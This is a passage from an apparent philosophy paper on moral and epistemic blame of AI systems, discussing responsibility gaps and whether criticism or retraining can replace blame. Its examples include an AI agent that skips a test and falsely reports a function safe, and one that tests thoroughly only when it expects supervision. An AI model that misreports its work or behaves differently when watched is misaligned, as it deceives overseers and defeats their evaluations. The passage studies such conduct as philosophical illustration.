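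In practice, the worry is harder to dismiss, because attention is limited and a protest addressed to a taxi puts no pressure on the company. The worry applies especially to Altehenger and colleagues' suggestion that their view might help close responsibility gaps. If people think blaming the system has closed a gap, they may stop looking for a person who could have prevented the harm. Anyone who defends blame by its useful effects also has to count this harmful one. Altehenger and Menges can allow for it, since they claim only a reason to blame that other reasons may outweigh. But the harmful effect could well outweigh that reason when a developer had the evidence and the means to prevent the harm.

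### What would carry over to epistemic blame

These arguments concern moral blame, and Travis's fault is not an epistemic one. But the contrast between Abegail and Babila has an epistemic counterpart. Suppose that two AI agents each report that a function is safe when it isn't. One relied on a test log that an intruder had altered, and the other skipped a quick test to finish sooner. Both reports are false, but only the second seems to show that the agent gives little weight to getting the answer right.

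This could support epistemic blame only if a concern for truth or evidence replaced good will, which is a substantial change. Travis's indifference is bad because of what he owes the man in the lane, but it isn't obvious that anyone owes anything to the truth about a function. If the second agent's indifference is bad only because the function runs a hospital's equipment, the blame is moral rather than epistemic. Smartt raised the same difficulty about the politician who ignores evidence on climate change.

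The useful effects of blame extend more easily to AI systems, but they may not require blame. Engineers can say that the agent's policy is bad and its reports are unreliable, and in doing so object to the skipped test, uphold a standard of care and discuss what that standard should be. They can also retrain the agent. Smartt's argument that criticism and the withdrawal of trust already serve the purposes of epistemic blame is stronger here than it is for people, because a machine's critics have no relationship with it that a response milder than blame would fail to acknowledge.

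An agential description could still be useful where a policy score misleads. Suppose an agent runs every worthwhile test when it expects someone to check its work, and skips them when it doesn't. Evaluators who score it under supervision will rate its policy as excellent, but someone who describes it as aiming to pass inspection rather than to find bugs will predict what it does when unsupervised. If that description explained its behaviour across many tasks, and if the agent could recognise a test it hadn't run as a reason to doubt its own report, it would be a much better candidate for agential norms than System E.
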